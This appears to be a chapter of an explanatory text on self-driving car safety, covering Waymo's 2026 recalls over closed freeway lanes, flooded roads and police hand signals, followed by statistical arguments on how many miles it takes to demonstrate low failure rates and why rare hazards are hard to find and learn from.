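In November 2025 Waymo began running its robotaxis on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. By spring 2026 some of them were driving into lanes that road crews had closed. The table follows the problem through 2026. The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. The autumn entries come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which cites documents from a later recall.

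| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One event: a car passed ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Reviewed it from 20 April, with the events below |
| 19 April | Five more events of the same kind in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June |
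| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | Kept operating on freeways |
| 9 November | Three more events | Stopped freeway rides on 11 November and later filed a new recall |

Waymo says that the ADS in the Bay Area cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car might detect the cones correctly and still steer between them because the planner rates something in its own lane as worse. In the second, the car treats the closed lane as open. Waymo does not state how many of the seven cars had each problem, or whether any had both.

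The June update addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down helps even when recognition is imperfect, because a slower car has more time to correct a mistake. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that before the update, in May, the robotaxi carrying him and his fiancée sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

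Waymo also made changes outside the software that drives the car. It improved its identification of planned roadworks and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered a work zone. It had already tried operational changes in April, after the events in Phoenix, but the seven cars in the Bay Area drove through cones about a month later. A list of planned closures can keep cars away from a ramp that the authorities have said they will close, but it is less useful when a crew closes a lane at short notice or a few hundred metres from the planned location.

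The June update did not fix the problem either. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

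On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment present, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken steps to correct similar ones in May. It will lift the order once Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The company emphasised that nobody was hurt and that no car hit anything.

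On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy. In the meantime, the cars stay off freeways.

The evidence that a fix fell short is stronger here than for the school buses. Waymo had named the causes, designed an update to address them and judged it good enough to put passengers back on freeways. Within about four months its cars were entering closed lanes again, on average once every four or five days between 1 October and 6 November. The update may still have reduced the rate, since Waymo had expanded its freeway service to Austin in September and more driving means encountering more closures. But a lower rate may not satisfy the DMV, which wants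 evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reviews the corrections and decides whether freeway trips can resume.

### Flooded roads and hand signals

An automated driving system can detect a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its driving system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects water that might be too deep to cross.

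This looks like a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, since Waymo mentions no broken part or recent software change. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, and stopping on a fast road for every patch of standing water would also be dangerous. But depth is hard to judge because the surface looks much the same whether the water is 5 or 50 centimetres deep, so the car needs a rule for what to do when it cannot estimate the depth.

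Waymo had no such rule ready, so it narrowed the ODD. On the day of the incident, it began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall in May, requires Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

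Narrowing the ODD works well when the car can easily stay out of the excluded conditions. A map shows which roads are freeways, but flooding is harder to predict because it depends on the last hour's rain and the state of the drains. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. The pause came within weeks of the new restrictions, which suggests that they did not exclude every flood the cars could meet.

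The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November. A human driver who sees an officer signal "stop" stays stopped when a van passes between them, but Waymo's software may have lost the instruction. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software similarly discarded what it had already recorded about the woman whenever it reclassified her. The published accounts of the Waymo collision are too short to show whether its software failed in a similar way or went wrong at some other step.

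### The same mistake in many cars

The seven cars that drove into closed lanes on one day all ran the same ADS, so their failures were not independent. Seven independent failures of this kind in a day would be very unlikely. In a correlated failure like this one, many vehicles fail in the same way at once because they share software and meet the same condition.

Suppose ten cars pass a lane closure in a night. If each car has an independent 1 in 100 chance of driving into the closure, an average of 0.1 cars drive into each closure, and the probability that seven or more do so is about one in a trillion. If instead 1 closure in 100 has a layout that misleads the software, so that all ten cars drive into that one and none into the rest, the average is the same but the probability that seven or more drive in is 1 in 100. Real fleets are somewhere in between, since cars arrive from different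 angles, in different light and with different traffic around them.

Human drivers also make the same mistakes as one another at a badly marked closure, but they differ in eyesight, caution and experience, and a driver who sees the car ahead get into trouble may well hold back. In Phoenix in December 2023, by contrast, two Waymo cars struck the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it. The pickup was facing backwards and hung at an angle to the tow truck, and the software mispredicted its movement both times.

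Because failures are correlated, seven cars that enter the same kind of closure on the same day are closer to one piece of evidence about the software than to seven. A fleet can therefore have a long clean record only because it has not yet met a layout that its software mishandles, and then have a cluster of failures within hours. The risk is also concentrated on people near the closure, because if one robotaxi drives through a road crew's cones, the next one will probably do the same.

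Shared software also lets a company update a whole fleet quickly. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 cars on the day of the incident, and it replaced the software behind the school bus fault in less than two weeks. No company could retrain thousands of human drivers that fast. But the school bus fault had also reached the fleet through a software update, in September. Installing a release on a few cars first would limit the damage from a bad one, but a fault that occurs only once in a million miles probably won't appear in those cars before the rest of the fleet gets the release.

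### What the filings leave out

Recall filings, like crash investigations, leave out the successes, so they cannot give a failure rate. None of Waymo's reports on school buses, freeways and floods says how many times its cars handled the same situation correctly. Twelve citations would mean that at least 1.2 per cent of encounters with stopped school buses went wrong if there were 1,000 encounters, but only 0.012 per cent or more if there were 100,000.

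NHTSA requested this figure in December 2025, when it asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's own. In public, the company has preferred to compare injury crashes. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is correct, a fleet that injures few people overall can still be bad at one task, especially one that makes up a tiny part of its driving.

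The filings also give little explanation of how the failures happened. The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three reports. The school bus report clearly explains elsewhere how two features interacted, but the flood report does not explain why the car kept going, and the freeway report does not distinguish between the two possible causes. The Tempe investigation identified a specific flaw that engineers at other companies could look for in their own software, while the freeway filing offers little that they could apply.

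A company also describes its own defects in the most favourable terms it can defend. In the school bus filing, Waymo points out that the car's sensors were fully functional while it drove past the bus. That offers some reassurance about a child in plain view, but drivers must stop by law partly because children step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a lidar can see them. The Santa Monica crash showed how little time a car has when a child appears from behind a parked vehicle.

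The number of recalls is not a reliable way to rank companies by safety. A failure enters the record only if somebody notices it and the company or the regulator decides that it is a defect. NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry because of a single media report and had no other incident on file, although Waymo's monitoring had already picked up at least one. Waymo's filing for its recall of 3,791 cars over floods describes one event, while its school bus recall came after 12 citations and a federal inquiry. A company that files after every first event will have more recalls than one that waits for a pattern, though its cars may be safer.

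## How many miles it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

Recall filings leave out the miles driven without incident, but companies know how far their fleets have driven. Even a dangerous fleet can, by chance, go for a while without killing anyone. If a fleet has driven a long way without a death, statistics can show how high its death rate could still be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that deaths occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that one death makes another neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Over n miles, the expected number of deaths is λn, and the probability of no deaths at all is:

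P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

A clean record is evidence against any rate that would have made such a record very unlikely. The usual threshold for "very unlikely" is 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = 2.996 and λ ≈ 3.0/n

After n miles without a death, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3.0/n. This means that if the true rate were higher than 3.0/n, a fleet would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of driving n miles without a death. It does not mean that the fleet has a 95 per cent probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

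Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this bound to the human death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles:

n = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. No known fleet was that large in 2016. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate it would cover the same distance in a little over two and a half years.

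Each death during the test raises the bound. The probability of at most one death is e^(−λn)(1 + λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is 4.74. The bound is therefore 4.74/n after one death, and 6.30/n after two. A fleet with one death needs 435 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the human rate, and a fleet with two needs 578 million.

Many fleets at least as safe as human drivers would fail the zero-failure test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance.

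The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. With the 2024 rate the test would take 252 million miles, and with the 2025 rate of 1.10 it would take 272 million. The level of confidence matters more. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million, but few people would accept that level as proof that a car is safe.

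### Why a close estimate takes billions of miles

The zero-failure bound gives only a ceiling. Estimating the rate itself takes much longer, because a count of random events typically varies by about its own square root. If a fleet has caused x deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √x of the estimate. For a margin of 20 per cent:

x = (1.96 ÷ 0.20)² ≈ 96 deaths

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing 96 deaths. A safer fleet would have to drive further to cause the same number, so its death rate would take longer to measure.

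Proving a modest improvement takes just as long. If a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would cause about 8.7 deaths over a billion miles, compared with about 10.9 for human drivers. That difference of about two deaths is smaller than the chance variation in the fleet's count, which is typically about three in either direction.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles, or more than a century at Waymo's 2025 pace. Showing a 5 per cent improvement with the same chance of success takes 215 billion miles, because the required distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the improvement. Even a fleet that halved the death rate would need more than a billion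 miles.

### Older arguments from aircraft and nuclear software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars, in the computers that control aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. By comparison, human drivers at 30 mph cause a death about every 3 million hours. Even at the aviation limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

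*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

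Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion more hours without failing, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours.

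Engineers hoped to shorten testing by recording how long a program runs between failures as they remove its faults, then extrapolating the trend. When Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs take so long to find because those that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the ones that rarely do. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

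Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but how much depends on whether its parts fail independently, which is also hard to test. If separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority decides, the system fails only when two versions are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and two perception systems trained on similar recordings may well miss the same pedestrian.

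A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all eight previous attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 90 per cent chance of succeeding next time. That is far too low for a system that must almost never fail.

Littlewood and Strigini later reviewed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and judged its basic message still valid. They said the limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence, although many readers thought they had set a fixed number. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was still uncertain whether the simulator was realistic and whether it judged the results correctly. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The target for the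 protection system of a planned British reactor was one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than for its predecessor, Sizewell B.

Road vehicles have an easier target. At 30 mph, 275 million miles takes about 9 million hours, which a large fleet can drive. But a developer can accumulate those hours only by putting many cars on public roads, and it wants the evidence before doing that. Kalra and Paddock also conclude that test driving cannot prove safety before release.

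### Which miles count

All these calculations assume that future miles will resemble those already driven. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and 1 mile in 100 was wet. The absence of deaths in those 2.75 million wet miles shows only that the death rate in the wet is below 109 per 100 million miles, which is 100 times the human average. If the company then expands to a city where 1 mile in 5 is wet, the overall death rate there could be as high as 22 per 100 million miles and still be consistent with the fleet's record.

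The Poisson calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and the seven Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes on one day show that they are not. Thousands of cars driving for a week in the same mild weather add two million miles but sample only one week of weather. If the main danger is an ice storm that comes every few years, the number of ice storms the fleet has driven through matters more than its mileage.

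Software changes are a bigger problem because they are so frequent. On the strictest view, the count of miles goes back to zero with every release. The Waymo release that caused cars to pass stopped school buses was used for about 18 million miles before the company finished replacing it. Even if nobody died in those miles, the zero-failure bound for that release alone would be 16.6 deaths per 100 million miles, 15 times the human rate. If a release is in use for only a few weeks, its own record can't demonstrate that it is as safe as a human driver.

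The strict view has some support, even though it seems too harsh when most of the program stays the same and most updates are probably improvements. The school bus release broke something that had worked before, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. In the journal version of their report, Kalra and Paddock add that improvements made during a multi-year test may mean that still more miles are needed. A long trend of improvement does not show that the latest release is better, because the trend describes earlier releases. If the latest one is worse, a forecast based on the trend will underestimate the failure rate until the new failures occur.

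### Adding what engineers know before the test

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. They may have tested it in simulation, checked its design, and fitted a simple backup system that can stop it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to include such evidence.

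Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. Nobody can justify such a detailed prior for a new car. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human one." Of all the priors that fit this statement, they use the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

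For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers (0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles) and a 10 per cent chance that it is slightly worse than they are (just over 1.09). A rate barely above the human rate is the hardest to rule out, because a much more dangerous car would soon cause deaths.

The initial odds that the car is safe enough are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply the odds by 19 ÷ 9 = 2.11. Over n miles, a clean record multiplies them by e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two rates per mile:

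n = ln(2.11) ÷ (0.0000000109 − 0.000000000109) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of the RAND figure, but the reduction disappears with a weaker initial belief. The table's results for 10 and 90 per cent come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Initial belief that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
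|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Engineers who start out 90 per cent sure need 69 million miles of road testing to reach 95 per cent, while those who are already 95 per cent sure need none. The mileage also depends on what they believe. If they are 90 per cent sure only that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, they need 137 million miles.

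With this method, the argument therefore depends mostly on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come partly from backup systems that are simple enough to verify by conventional means because they do not use machine learning. This is reasonable, but a backup has to respond correctly to the failures that occur, and the Cruise car's pull-over function in San Francisco did not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to work out how to justify such strong beliefs. A company that wants to launch a service also has a reason to be confident, so someone outside the company should check the figure.

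Under the same 90 per cent belief, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. That belief allows for the car being almost perfect, in which case a death would be nearly impossible. The least favourable prior puts as much weight as the belief allows on this possibility, so a death becomes strong evidence that the car is worse than human drivers. Much of the increase comes from the method's caution, since the same death raises the RAND requirement only from 275 million miles to 435 million.

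The method also offers a compromise between keeping all the old miles after a change and discarding them. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company then installs new software or moves to another city. How far it must drive again depends on how sure engineers are that the death rate will be no higher than before:

- If they are certain, no new miles are needed.
- If they are 99 per cent sure, the car needs about 19 million new miles without a death.
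- If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million.

One per cent of doubt therefore adds slightly more miles than Waymo's school bus release ever drove. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed when starting again with the original 90 per cent belief, because that belief was about the old software or the old city, and being 80 per cent sure that the new version is no worse is a weaker starting point. Engineers who have good direct evidence about the new version should use it.

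### Counting injuries and near misses instead

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure their rates sooner. Kalra and Paddock compare the miles needed to measure each, using 2013 rates for human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
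| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on humans, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

This is why Waymo researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) could attempt a comparison of injury crashes after just 7.14 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), later covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police. A count of 64 is enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 25 per cent. Fifty million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

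Estimating an ADS's death rate from its injury rate requires assuming that its ratio of injuries to deaths is roughly the same as that of human drivers. Human drivers in 2013 caused about 71 reported injuries for every death. Suppose an ADS prevents 80 per cent of injuries, mostly by avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic, but has a rare fault that makes it hit things at full speed. If it causes one death for every 14 injuries, its death rate is the same as the human one. The ratio could equally shift in the ADS's favour, for example because it never drives drunk. Only data on serious crashes can show how the ratio differs, and those data take longer to collect. A ratio measured on city streets may also not hold on freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

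Comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers also have to count the same events. Robotaxi companies report small bumps that human drivers often don't. IIHS judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes it examined were likely to be police-reportable. Kalra and Paddock put the human crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles after allowing for unreported crashes, twice the reported figure. Using the wrong human rate could make a fleet look twice as safe as it is, or half as safe.

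Near misses are even more common. The best-known count is of disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands over control. Zhao and colleagues argue against using this count to measure safety. Cautious drivers take over when there is no danger, and some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. Disengagements can also fall because automation complacency leads people to catch fewer mistakes. A company judged by this figure has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening. Near misses are more useful for finding specific weaknesses, because engineers can examine each one and correct the cause before it leads to a crash.

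## Why rare situations are hard to collect and to learn from

Correcting the causes of near misses one by one may not make a car much safer if there are many different kinds of failure, and the overall failure rate does not show how many there are.

### When fixing failures one by one stalls

In each of two hypothetical worlds, a car averages 10,000 miles between hazards that its software mishandles. The simple world has 10 kinds of these hazards, and the car meets each kind every 100,000 miles on average. The varied world has 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each kind every billion miles on average. A developer drives a million miles in each world and permanently fixes the software's handling of each kind of hazard the first time it appears.

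If a car meets a kind of hazard every m miles on average, the chance that it has not yet appeared after n miles is e^(−n/m). This is also the share of the original hazard that remains:

Simple world: e^(−1,000,000 ÷ 100,000) = e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%

Varied world: e^(−1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9%

In the simple world, the developer fixes all 10 kinds within about 300,000 miles on average, which almost eliminates the hazard. In the varied world, the developer does ten times as much work, fixing about 100 kinds, but the hazard falls by only about 0.1 per cent. The car now meets an unfixed kind every 10,010 miles.

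In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman makes the same comparison with rarer hazards. He assumes a billion miles of testing, with one unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each kind about 10 times. With 100,000 kinds, they see only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by fixing the failures found while driving.

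That conclusion is conditional, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. Real roads probably have some common hazards and many rare ones. Suppose half the hazards come from 5 of the simple world's kinds and half from 50,000 of the varied world's kinds. Over the first million miles, the distance between hazards doubles from 10,000 miles to about 20,000. Over the second million, it grows by only another 20 miles. Extrapolating from the first million miles would therefore greatly overestimate the later improvement.

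Whether a tail is heavy also depends on how far a fleet drives. In the varied world, halving the hazard takes 693 million miles, which Waymo's fleet would cover in less than seven years at its autumn 2025 pace. The fleet would meet about 50,000 hazards in that time, so this is not a comfortable method, but it does make progress. With Koopman's figure of 100 billion miles between encounters with each kind, the same fleet would need more than 600 years to halve the hazard.

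Both calculations assume that the list of hazards stays the same, but real roads keep changing. They also assume that little harm occurs between the first encounter and the fix. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that this second assumption can fail when hazards arrive together. At Halloween, for example, cars across a city may meet pedestrians in strange costumes on the same evening, long before engineers can fix the problem.

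### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can get some idea of which world it is in by counting repeats. Estimating how common each kind of situation is from its share of the log gives every unseen kind a probability of zero. This estimate leaves out what statisticians call the missing mass, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

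Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a simple estimate of it during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

This works because an entry whose kind appears only once in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the other entries. The share of such entries is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of entries, and the next observation should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

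After 200,000 miles, a car in either imaginary world will have met about 20 hazards. In the simple world, perhaps 3 of the 10 kinds will have appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent, compared with a true figure of 13.5 per cent. In the varied world, all 20 hazards will almost certainly be different, so the estimate is 100 per cent. Twenty hazards are enough to tell the two worlds apart, as long as the developer keeps logging each kind after fixing it, because otherwise there would be no repeats to count.

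For ordinary software, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates how many program behaviours testing has missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It treats each test input as an animal and each behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species. In a total of 8.2 months of testing on six open-source programs with a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs automatically, the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as testing went on. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has yet exposed an error, the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error, because a first error would itself be a new behaviour.

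A car's log is harder to use in this way. The estimate applies only to driving like that in the log, so a log from Phoenix can't be used to estimate the missing mass for driving in snow. It measures how often unseen situations occur, but not how severe they are. It also depends on how situations are grouped. If a mattress, a deer and a fallen cyclist are all labeled "object in road", the log will appear to have few gaps. Finally, the estimate counts a situation as covered after one sighting, but a learned system usually needs more than one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum number of observations for each state, so that situations seen only a few times can also count as gaps, but it applies this method to sensing devices, not vehicles.

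*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of categories matters. The researchers cut drone recordings of German motorways into three-second scenarios, each with one car and up to eight neighbours. They used a neural network to sort 9,841 of these into 64, 128 or 253 categories, then simulated how many scenarios a dataset needs for 95 per cent confidence that it contains every category above a given frequency.

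| Frequency of the category that might be missing | Scenarios needed with 64 categories | With 128 | With 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The figures for 64 categories are close to the 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 that the zero-failure bound of 3.0/n gives for these frequencies. The top row jumps because finer sorting creates known categories rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the dataset has to contain those too.

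Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their formula required. They also balanced the data to make lane changes as common as staying in lane, so the frequencies are not those of a real motorway. The bigger limitation is that their categories describe only positions and speeds, so a mattress on the road would not get its own category however many hours the drone recorded.

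Even the rarest category in the table is common by road-safety standards. A three-second scenario that makes up one in 100,000 comes up about every 83 hours of driving, while human drivers at 30 mph cause a death about every 3 million hours. Recording a situation that rare just once, with the same confidence, would take 9 million hours, and a single recording provides very little to learn from.

### Ordinary features in new combinations

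Ordinary features of traffic can combine to produce 100,000 kinds of hazard. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a basic driving task, such as a left turn across traffic, by features that are present or absent. Three independent features, such as oncoming traffic or pedestrians, give 2³ = 8 classes of scenario, so a test drive that contains one class covers 12.5 per cent of them. Twenty features give just over a million classes, and 30 give more than a billion. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking where there is only one lane, but many remain.

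Suppose there are 20 such features and each is present independently a tenth of the time. None is rare. The number of ways to choose 5 of the 20 is 15,504, and the chance of meeting one particular set of five and nothing else is:

0.1⁵ × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.000002, or about 1 situation in 490,000

Together these sets make up 3.2 per cent of all situations. A car would meet one of them about every 30 situations, and nearly every time it would be a combination the car had seldom or never met before. Everyday features can therefore produce a heavy tail when they combine. Because real features are not independent (rain brings umbrellas and reflections, for example), some combinations are much more common than the calculation implies and others much rarer.

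Most new combinations are harmless. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. This combination needs special work only if the software handles the four features worse together than separately, for instance if glare hides the pedestrian until the car is too close to stop on the ice. Engineers would have to find the few combinations like this among thousands that cause no trouble.

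The stop sign in a road worker's hand was one example of interacting features. Koopman adds others from around schools, such as a stop paddle hanging loosely at someone's side, which a car should disregard, and a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. A detector that finds stop signs perfectly could still get these wrong.

Local customs add further combinations. Koopman's examples include families walking to worship on a Friday evening, and students running from their buses across a busy road just before university classes begin. A developer can record people crossing roads anywhere, but must know the neighbourhood to learn when to expect these crossings.

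### The curse of rarity

Once a fleet has recorded a rare situation, the software still has to learn from it among millions of ordinary recordings. The preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) analyses why this is difficult.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters, then applies the average change. This average estimates the gradient, the direction that would most improve performance over all driving. If the estimate varies greatly from batch to batch, the steps go in different directions and the network learns slowly.

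Suppose that only 1 example in 1,000 shows when to brake for a hidden pedestrian, and that each of these pushes the network one unit towards earlier braking. Every other example pushes it one unit in either direction at random. In a batch of 10,000, the informative examples add up to about 10 units towards earlier braking, while the random pushes from the rest typically add up to about 100 units in one direction or the other. The network therefore moves towards later braking on about 46 per cent of batches. If the training program ignored the ordinary examples, the total would be about 10 units, give or take 3, and almost always towards earlier braking.

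Liu and Feng prove a general version. Let Y be the push from one example, μ its average, and p the fraction of examples that are informative. They assume two things:

- The pushes from ordinary examples average zero, so leaving them out does not change the expected gradient.
- The square of the push is independent of whether the example is informative. In symbols, E[Y² × I] = p × E[Y²], where I is 1 for an informative example and 0 for any other.

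The variance per example is then E[Y²] − μ² with all the data, and p × E[Y²] − μ² with only the informative data. The second is at most p times the first, so training only on informative data cuts the variance by a factor of at least 1/p. In the braking example, 1/p is 1,000. If one example in a million is informative, it is a million.

In the 2024 *Nature Communications* version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. They define rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/p, so this means only that the variance grows in proportion to 1/p.

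The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument. Liu and Feng defend it as roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random and every example pushes them about equally hard. They add that the assumption keeps the theorem tidy and that the problem does not strictly depend on it. But a network that has already learned ordinary driving makes small errors on ordinary examples, so those examples push the parameters less. If their push in the braking example shrinks from 1 unit to 0.1, ignoring them reduces the variance by a factor of about 11 instead of 1,000, which makes the curse much milder but does not remove it.

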